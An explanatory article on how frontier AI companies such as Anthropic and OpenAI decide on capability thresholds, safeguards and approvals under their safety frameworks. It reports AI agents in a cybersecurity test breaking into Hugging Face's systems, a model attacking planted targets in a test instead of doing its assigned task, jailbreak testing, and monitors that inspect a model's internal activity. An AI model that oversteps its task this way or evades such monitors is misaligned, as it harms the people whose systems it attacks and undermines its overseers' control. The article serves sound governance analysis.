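# Who Decides on Safety Inside Frontier AI Companies

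## The decisions a safety framework creates

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers have since written their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

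Most frameworks rest on a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will have certain protections in place before going further. A capability threshold describes the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, and security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters that anyone who copied them could use to run it). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that their shared features include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the matching safeguards are ready.

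Even with a written framework, someone inside the company has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, whether the safeguards will hold, and whether to go ahead. Who makes these decisions varies a good deal from one company to the next.

### Why test results do not settle the matter

A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have managed using the tools of 2021. Testing this directly would mean giving novices the means to make a pathogen, so staff test stand-ins, such as whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI sets in advance the automated test scores that indicate a possible crossing, but bases the finding on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It also treats any single round of testing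 as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better tools and prompting may later draw more out of the same model.

Until October 2024, Anthropic had a stricter policy that relied on tests specified in advance. It then replaced those tests with a requirement that staff make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or prove too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Those are fair reasons, but outsiders can no longer compare a model's score with a preset limit.

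Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is hard to measure. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. In the policy's worked example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. To apply this test, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

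Careful readers of the same evidence do disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November, after Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what they call Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 9 November, in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the research threshold, and that the assessment was uncertain. The next day it amended its prospectus, the document it files for investors, to declare that threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article, quotes the company's explanation that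 it went by what it expects of future models and its overall rate of progress, not by what it had observed in current ones.

Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, and the policy's wording allows for both because it covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. But a great deal depends on whether the company asks about one model or about the direction of its research, and a person has to choose which question to ask.

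OpenAI's handling of its Astra model raises a different problem, the standard of proof. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two levels, in cybersecurity. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had gathered more evidence and believed that Astra did meet the threshold, which had not changed. A company needs much less evidence to conclude that it cannot rule something out than to conclude that it believes it, so one that starts its strongest safeguards at the first finding will act sooner than one that waits for the second.

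A determination is a formal internal judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are enough.

### One model from test to release

In this invented example, a developer has trained a model named Heron. The company has a safety framework with a threshold for helping novices make biological weapons, and its staff have agreed to treat a score of 70% on an automated test of laboratory know-how as a sign that a model may have crossed it.

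Heron scores 74%. The testing team then runs a slower trial in which forty novices attempt a harmless procedure that resembles the dangerous one, twenty with Heron and twenty with an ordinary internet connection. Five people in the Heron group succeed and three in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Two evaluators reasonably interpret these results differently. One suspects that some test questions leaked into Heron's training data, so the 74% overstates its ability. The other thinks the novices had too little practice with the model, so the trial understates the danger.

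Someone now has to decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. Under OpenAI's rules, they could conclude that it has, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper research. Heron's developer is cautious and treats the threshold as crossed.

The company then has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Engineers add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, monitoring to catch users who get round it, and tighter security for the weights. Outside testers spend sixty hours attacking the filter and get through once. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Under either wording, someone still has to judge whether one break in sixty hours is acceptable. Approval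 may also come with conditions, such as giving access only to vetted laboratories.

Some risk remains whatever the safeguards achieve. This is called residual risk, and somebody has to accept it. OpenAI requires an estimate of it in the paperwork for each model that needs safeguards, and Anthropic separates an analysis of the "leftover risk" from an explanation of whether the benefits justify it. The separation is a good idea, because accepting a risk is different from estimating one. A biologist can estimate how likely a determined amateur is to get past Heron's filter and what he could do next, but her training gives her no special standing on whether a company may impose that risk on people who were never asked.

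A developer may argue here that its model's marginal risk is low, meaning that the model adds little to the risk other developers' models already impose. If a rival's model gives the same help behind a weaker filter, Heron may add very little. This argument can be true, but every developer can make it about every other, which is presumably why both companies attach conditions to it. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to adjust its safeguards on this ground only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer.

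The developer must then decide whether to go ahead, first with internal deployment (use by its own staff and systems) and later with release to customers. Heron's engineers will want to use the model weeks before any customer does. Internal deployment can be the more dangerous step if the model can break into computer systems or speed up AI research, because trouble would start on the company's own network. It matters much less if the risk lies in advice to amateurs, since only a few hundred employees would be using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November after a series of security incidents, describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment.

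Four months after release, a hobbyist publishes a reliable way to get past Heron's filter. Somebody has to review the finding on safeguards, which may have been wrong from the start or may have been right then but is now out of date. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to discuss whether certain internal deployments it approved between reports still look reasonable given what has emerged since.

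### Five powers

Several people or bodies are involved at each of these steps, and the usual words for their roles ("oversight", "review", "sign-off") obscure what they can do. Separating five powers makes this clearer.

Assessing means establishing the facts: what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk is left. Recommending means advising the person who decides, who is free to ignore the advice. Approval is a stronger power, because nothing goes ahead until the holder agrees. Someone with the power to reverse can undo a decision that has already taken effect. Being informed means learning what others have decided, with whatever influence that knowledge brings.

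Companies' descriptions often blur these distinctions. OpenAI wrote in its November post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a group of staff, and "overseen by" a board committee. That wording alone doesn't make clear whether the committee could stop a release. The appendix to the Preparedness Framework is clearer. The advisory group assesses and recommends, the chief executive or a delegate approves, the committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse decisions.

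In the Heron example, the outside testers have just reported their one break in sixty hours. The company has a testing team, an advisory group, a chief executive and a board committee. The advisory group thinks the break came too easily and wants two more months of work on the filter. The chief executive thinks the filter is fine, knows a competitor is about to launch, and wants to release Heron on Tuesday. The committee next meets on Thursday of the following week. The company's organization chart is the same in every row below.

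| Who holds which power | What happens to Heron |
|---|---|
| The group recommends, the chief executive approves, the committee is informed | Heron is public on Tuesday. The committee hears about it nine days later. |
| The group recommends, the chief executive approves, the committee can reverse | Heron is public on Tuesday. The committee can order its withdrawal after nine days of use. |
| The group recommends, the chief executive and the committee must both approve | Heron waits at least until the committee meets, and longer if the committee sides with the group. |
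| The group and the chief executive must both approve | Heron waits two months, unless the group changes its mind or somebody changes the group. |

Much of the difference between the two powers is in what happens when the committee doesn't act. If the committee must approve Heron's release, the model stays unreleased, whereas if the committee can only reverse the release, the model stays on the market. Busy part-time directors will sometimes fail to take up a question, so the choice between these powers matters even if the directors are wise and the chief executive is honest.

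The power to reverse a decision also matters only to the extent that the decision can be undone. A company that runs Heron on its own servers can switch it off in minutes. If it has published the weights, or if a thief has copied them during those nine days, the committee cannot recall the copies. For an open release, the power to reverse therefore gives the committee little more than the right to be informed.

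The power to assess gets less attention than it should because it looks technical. In the Heron case, the evaluator suspected that test questions had leaked into the training data. If the testing team had accepted her view and reported Heron as below the threshold, none of the four rows would have applied. The group would have had no determination on safeguards to dispute, and the chief executive could have released Heron that week in full compliance with the framework. A finding about the quality of a test can therefore matter more than the final approval. So can the decision about whether the framework covers a model at all, which the advisory group makes in ambiguous cases at OpenAI.

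A body's power can also vary from one decision to another. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and its accompanying plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body of trustees, learn of the decision afterwards. But if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. Their power therefore depends on whether someone judges the argument's role to be major.

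### Where the rules come from

The demand that companies say who does all this became international in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds. Under the governance clause, they also promised to build internal accountability structures, keep them under review, and assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the other commitments. The clause let each company choose the roles and how much power each would have.

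The practice predates the Seoul meeting, since OpenAI's trial framework of December 2023 already included a Safety Advisory Group. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments and cited that group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which it had announced in the same month as the Seoul meeting.

Most of these arrangements are still the companies' own rules, and Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework. Laws have added some duties since 2025, chiefly the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI address these duties in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Companies can still rewrite their main frameworks, including how they divide powers. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite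 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own.

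## How thresholds and safeguards are judged and recorded

OpenAI and Anthropic both require their staff to write these judgments down. Each OpenAI report covers one model as it moves towards release, while Anthropic's main report describes, every few months, the risks of all the models it has released and of some that only its staff use. The two companies' reports were once more alike. Anthropic introduced separate reports on capabilities and safeguards in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted a similar pair in April 2025, acknowledging the parallel in a footnote. Ten months later, Anthropic replaced its pair with a single Risk Report.

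### OpenAI's Capabilities Report

The first decision is whether a model needs a report. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI examines any release that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. This covers every frontier model it plans to offer to customers. It also covers agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that only employees will use, if they substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI must re-examine an old model if its release terms change enough, for example if OpenAI publishes its weights or lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).

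Staff then run automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. To see the model at its most dangerous, they use its most capable settings, the best supporting software available and a version that almost never refuses a request. For biological weapons, specialists wrote tests covering five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a preset score treated as a sign that the model may have crossed the real threshold.

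The results go into the Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model crossed the threshold, did not cross it, or needs deeper study. The group may conclude that a model is below the threshold "if the scalable evaluations did not cross their indicative thresholds", but the framework has no matching sentence for a model that scored above them. Heron, the invented model that scored 74% against an indicative threshold of 70%, would therefore normally go to deeper study. The group could still discount the score if it thought the test was unsound, because OpenAI also promises to judge all the evidence holistically.

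Deeper study (a "deep dive") can include attacks by human experts, laboratory trials, tests by outside evaluators and anything else the group requests. These are slow and expensive, and OpenAI says it now releases models too often to rely on them every time. It uses them periodically to check that the automated tests still work. For many releases, the most recent evidence is probably a set of automated test scores.

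In its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets its legal duties, OpenAI writes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. For much of the time since May 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic have been unable to rule out that some of their models had reached a threshold, without having established that they did.

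### OpenAI's Safeguards Report

OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally determined that it has. Staff list the plausible ways the release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. They also choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and set a passing mark. They consider harm from malicious users separately from harm the model causes itself because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not intend.

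For a malicious user, OpenAI can argue that the model will refuse to help, that monitors will catch the user in time, or that the user will never get access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model cannot carry out the harm by itself, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it has no channel through which to act. For each plausible known route to harm, at least one of these arguments has to apply.

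The framework's appendix suggests ways to test the arguments, though only as illustrations. Attackers working for OpenAI can record how much effort they need to get past the model's refusals, or how many accounts they can open before anyone notices. Engineers can time how long they take to fix a known jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's restrictions). OpenAI has abandoned an older method, in which staff reran the capability tests on the protected model, and calls it flawed. A protected model could refuse every question in the test and still help somebody who had found a jailbreak.

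The finished Safeguards Report has to match each route to harm with its safeguards, set out how well those work, estimate the residual risk and admit any notable limitations in the information. The advisory group then has three findings open to it:

- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and it recommends release.
- It wants more evidence about how well the safeguards work.
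- It finds the safeguards inadequate, and it recommends stronger ones or a different kind of release.

Even an adverse finding includes a way for the product to proceed. OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. The recommendations go to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides.

OpenAI has never given a number for how much confidence is enough. When it announced the current framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but the framework sets no maximum probability of disaster or similar limit. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic faulted the revision over its level of assurance and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". Publishing the passing marks for individual safeguards before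 the tests could do much to answer the question, but the framework does not require OpenAI to do so.

### Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report, then ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for bad methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The drafters may use the criticism to improve the text, but Anthropic also sends the criticism to the two executives who approve the report, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a good rule because it prevents drafters from withholding objections they dispute. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the objections.

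The report has to explain which threats the company chose to assess and why, give the evidence on what each model can do and how it behaves, and describe the safeguards in place. The analysis then goes threat by threat. The policy names four:

- help for people with basic training who want to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help for well-resourced teams that want to make new kinds
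- sabotage by misaligned systems on which an organization relies heavily
- automated research that moves fast enough to threaten international security

For each, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether and why the benefits justify it.

OpenAI may not release a model above its High threshold until it finds the safeguards sufficient. Anthropic has had no such general rule since February 2026. In its policy, Anthropic lists the protections it thinks every developer should have at each threshold, but says it cannot commit to all of them alone because a careful developer that paused might hand the lead to careless ones. It does promise to keep at least its current protections against weapons misuse, and to delay development in some circumstances,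 such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Outside those cases, Anthropic must make a written argument when a threshold is crossed. The Risk Report could, in principle, describe a serious danger and conclude that the company should carry on. When Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the policy requires the company to acknowledge risks that are significant in absolute terms. This makes the report more candid than a release announcement, but much depends on the quality of its argument.

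Because the reports are periodic, a new model may reach customers months before the next report. Anthropic therefore produces a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must produce a similar analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Each Risk Report must also describe where the company's practice departed from what the previous report described, and how that affected the risk.

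OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires the company's written justification for accepting a model's risks to include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update the report on its most capable models, though it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

### What staff and the public can read

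| Document | What it covers | Who inside the company sees it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report (OpenAI) | One model's test results | The advisory group; any employee may ask for a summary of the results | For major releases, the scope of testing, the results by risk category and the reasons for the decision |
| Safeguards Report (OpenAI) | The protections for one release and the risk that remains | The advisory group; any employee may ask for a summary of its recommendation | Information about the safeguards, if the model is above the High threshold |
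| Risk Report (Anthropic) | All released models and certain internal ones | At least 200 employees in full; other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted copy | A redacted version of the report itself |

OpenAI publishes an account of its findings, usually in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), and may summarize or redact it to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic publishes an edited copy of the internal document. It must disclose every redaction and tries to give a brief reason for each, so outsiders can see where something is missing, whereas OpenAI's system cards don't mark omissions. Under some conditions, Anthropic must also show outside reviewers the parts it withholds from the public.

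Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were entitled to read the unredacted report. The company then restricted access because some of the information was both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive, and because its workforce was growing. It would still be hard to get a misleading report past two hundred readers, who can raise concerns if they think the public version is misleading.

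OpenAI's two frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. This is far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. When it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. To understand why OpenAI considered a model safe enough, a reader has to check which definition of harm the company used.

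### Precaution in place of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models.

Under the policy of the time, Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards unless staff could make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold. If the policy had required proof that the model had crossed the threshold, the same evidence would have allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 with weaker protections. Much of the caution in this decision therefore came from a choice Anthropic made in October 2024, when no product was waiting for release.

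Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, and the entry for that October describes its plans for ASL-3. Classifiers, which are models that screen text, would check requests and answers in real time. Other systems would analyse conversations afterwards, and staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Vetted partners with a good reason could get looser filters. The plan also included a security rule that no single person could authorize access to the model weights.

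On 14 May 2025, about a week before the release that first required it to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard must withstand. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The company reasoned that the danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give them one. That is a sensible argument about weapons advice, but Anthropic would have been in a better position to make it a year earlier.

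Precaution is a relatively light burden when the safeguards are filters, because a false alarm means some unnecessary refusals and extra computing. It would be far more burdensome at the threshold for automated AI research, where Anthropic recommends protection against theft by the best-resourced attackers and close controls on its own staff, including the chief executive. A company therefore has more reason to look for grounds to say that a model has not crossed that threshold.

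On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which described a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a misaligned model and explained how it had reduced them. Anthropic added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

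The log entry gives no score to support the finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It refers instead to a promise Anthropic made when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, to publish a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report on the same day as the determination. In effect, it did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required while maintaining that the model had not crossed it.

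As Anthropic pointed out, this was better than relying on the subjective assessment alone. It was still a weaker precaution than the one Anthropic took for Opus 4, when it responded to doubt about the threshold by applying everything the threshold required. Here, it chose which requirements to meet.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the threshold for automating entry-level work. The current threshold for automated research is much higher. The new policy gives sabotage its own threshold and requires Risk Reports to discuss that threat. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds that models would reach earlier or that staff could measure more easily.

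### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI based the first of its two statements about Astra on a few days of internal testing and expert opinion. It reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August 2026 and published it the next day, without test scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

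OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold when the paper was published.

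Some of this was a response to an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The finding of 7 August added one requirement, monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, and put Astra work under the strictest security rules.

By 1 September OpenAI had results to publish showing that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so they built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two unreported flaws and used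 them in an attack.

Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

This is strong evidence, but OpenAI still had to interpret it. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the post gives results for a browser, its engine and one operating system. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have argued that these were not yet "many". The threshold also refers to attacks "without human intervention", and the post does not describe how much the experts who led the assessments steered the model. OpenAI looked at the evidence "all together" and found that Astra had crossed the threshold.

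In the same post, OpenAI said its safeguards were sufficient for release. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the targets instead of doing its assigned work. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

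Astra failed to refuse about one forbidden request in twelve, so the case for release depended on the other safeguards: classifiers, closer scrutiny of risky accounts, and limiting the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers. The post gives no comparable figures for these safeguards, which OpenAI said it would describe further in the system card. It also omits the passing marks that staff are supposed to choose under the framework. OpenAI announced its conclusion before it had all the evidence, since its own testers were still running a new round of attacks, though it could have changed its mind before launch.

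For models at the Critical level, OpenAI's framework also requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text specifies none, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. In August, OpenAI took a narrower step than a halt, stopping certain training, including some for Astra, for two weeks and then continuing smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August, four days before it declared the model Critical.

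Nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted from its framework which work would stop and which would continue. OpenAI has a reasonable defence, since it had not yet found that Astra was Critical and the controls it described in August and September could count as the missing standard.

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework to unify its safeguards across training and release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The Capabilities and Safeguards Reports mostly come before a release, but with Astra much of the risk arose on OpenAI's own network well before that.

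### Who says what the words mean

A dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework became public in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think this model had shown such autonomy.

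Both readings have some basis in the text. The framework's table of thresholds has one column for risks and another for safeguards. For High cyber ability, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The autonomy condition appears in the risk column, which says that a model able to get around OpenAI's technical controls might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's management of every other risk.

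The watchdog has the stronger argument on the wording alone, because a drafter who wanted to limit the requirement could have written the limit into it. OpenAI has a fair point about purpose, since a model that cannot act for long by itself is much less likely to cause this kind of harm. The dispute mattered because cybersecurity was the only category in the framework that triggered safeguards against misalignment, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted.

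OpenAI could reach its conclusion under the framework without narrowing the requirement, because one accepted argument in a Safeguards Report is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement applies only to models that have this ability. On the broader reading, the company has to demonstrate in a report that the model lacks it and state the limitations of the evidence, and the advisory group has to accept the report. The tests might be identical, but only the broader reading guarantees that somebody has to defend them.

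Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model, and it oversees adherence. The framework does not specify who interprets the rest of the text, so in practice the company does. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act complicates this because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the Midas Project also alleged a breach of that law. Since May, OpenAI has made its commitments under the Act in the Frontier Governance Framework, which describes High cyber ability in similar terms but attaches no fixed list of safeguards to it. In that document, OpenAI promises to keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level and to tailor its measures to the model, so outsiders have much less text to hold the company to.

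Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", while changes to the text need the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This division is sensible, but a generous enough interpretation can have the same effect as an amendment without going to the board.

Anthropic has had to deal with ambiguous wording in its safety policy at least twice. In 2024 its staff replaced the autonomy tests specified in the policy with ones they thought better, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring a policy change first. Anthropic disclosed this in a review of the policy's first year, along with a round of tests that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case and promised to clarify ambiguities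 proactively. In April 2026, readers pointed out that the policy's phrase "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic amended the policy to specify capabilities before any model's status had publicly depended on the difference.

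## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) settles ambiguities of this kind, helps approve the company's Risk Reports, and receives complaints that the company has broken its own policy.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research group on AI governance, lists the promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer among the procedural commitments in the first version of the policy, from September 2023. Anthropic expanded the officer's duties in October 2024 and kept the post in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story about the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic is considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models.

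Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, served as Responsible Scaling Officer during the policy's first year and was chief technology officer when he gave up the post in October 2024. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, succeeded him while remaining chief science officer. Both men therefore held the post part-time, and the policy does not require a full-time officer. Anthropic was recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling when Kaplan took over, which suggests that it expected someone else to do much of the daily work.

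Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report spends more than sixty pages on the threat from misaligned models alone. It argues for eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the officer has to judge whether the arguments hold up.

Version 3.4 doesn't name the officer, so Anthropic could replace him without amending the policy or updating its changelog. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss him.

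### The six duties

Anthropic lists six duties and adds that the officer's job is not limited to them.

The officer proposes updates to the policy "as needed". Under a separate clause, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the board together. The officer could draft a stricter rule than the chief executive wants, but the policy gives him no way to propose it to the board alone.

The officer's strongest power may be approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions. The policy doesn't define "relevant", and it sets out an approval procedure only for Risk Reports and the plans that go with them, not for the separate analyses of models released between reports. The officer's authority over those releases therefore rests only on the line about "relevant" decisions.

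The officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Suppose a cloud company wants to sell access to Heron, the invented model from earlier, through its own servers and with its own weaker filter. Under a policy like Anthropic's, the officer could object before anyone signed, but Heron's developer wouldn't have to drop the contract.

The officer's oversight of implementation includes "the allocation of sufficient resources", which can require a large share of the company's budget. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic estimated that its ASL-3 security standard would require 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The policy gives the officer no budget of his own, and he now has fewer numbers to cite when arguing for resources. Until October 2024, the policy specified 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities during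 testing. Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort an adversary would make, which is closer to what matters but much easier to argue about when computing power is short.

The Responsible Scaling Officer receives and addresses reports that the company may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can choose to take these reports to someone else, including an executive who doesn't report to him.

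Finally, the officer interprets the policy and judges how it applies. Much can depend on these judgments. In its November determination, for example, Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met without finding that any particular model had met it. The prospectus sentence Zinner quotes attributes the determination to the company without naming who made it.

This matters because the policy requires a full external review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that the company concludes has crossed the automated research threshold. If the threshold is met but no particular model has met it, one could reasonably argue either way about whether the next Risk Report covers a highly capable model, and the officer would decide. The stakes are modest for now, since METR has reviewed the research section of the August report with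 access to a private version. But that review was voluntary, and Anthropic could decline to repeat it.

### If the chief executive and the officer disagree

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve each Risk Report. They "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to deploy or develop models.

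The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The most natural reading is that both must agree, since the report goes to both for approval and the officer's duties include approving such decisions. That would give the officer a veto. But the wording also allows the two to decide together, with the CEO prevailing if they can't agree, as would happen on most questions in most companies.

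A veto would also have uncertain effects. If the officer thought the section on sabotage was too weak, he could refuse to approve the report. But most of the models the report covers are already on sale, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw them during the dispute. The company also has to publish its reports on schedule, which puts pressure on him to approve them.

A refusal had clearer consequences under version 2.2, although that version had no rule for disagreements either. It required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold unless the company could show otherwise, and to restrict deployment and further scaling unless it could show that its safeguards met the required standard. A deadlock between the two approvers would arguably have counted as a failure to show these things, so the cautious outcome would have followed automatically.

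The current policy doesn't forbid an officer who loses the argument from going to the board. The two executives must report their decision to the board and the trust, but the policy doesn't require them to mention a disagreement between themselves. One more sentence in the policy could fix this, either by requiring disputed reports to go to the board or by holding back new releases until the two agree.

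As an exception, the board and the trust must approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk, whether or not the two executives agree.

### What changed between version 2.2 and version 3.4

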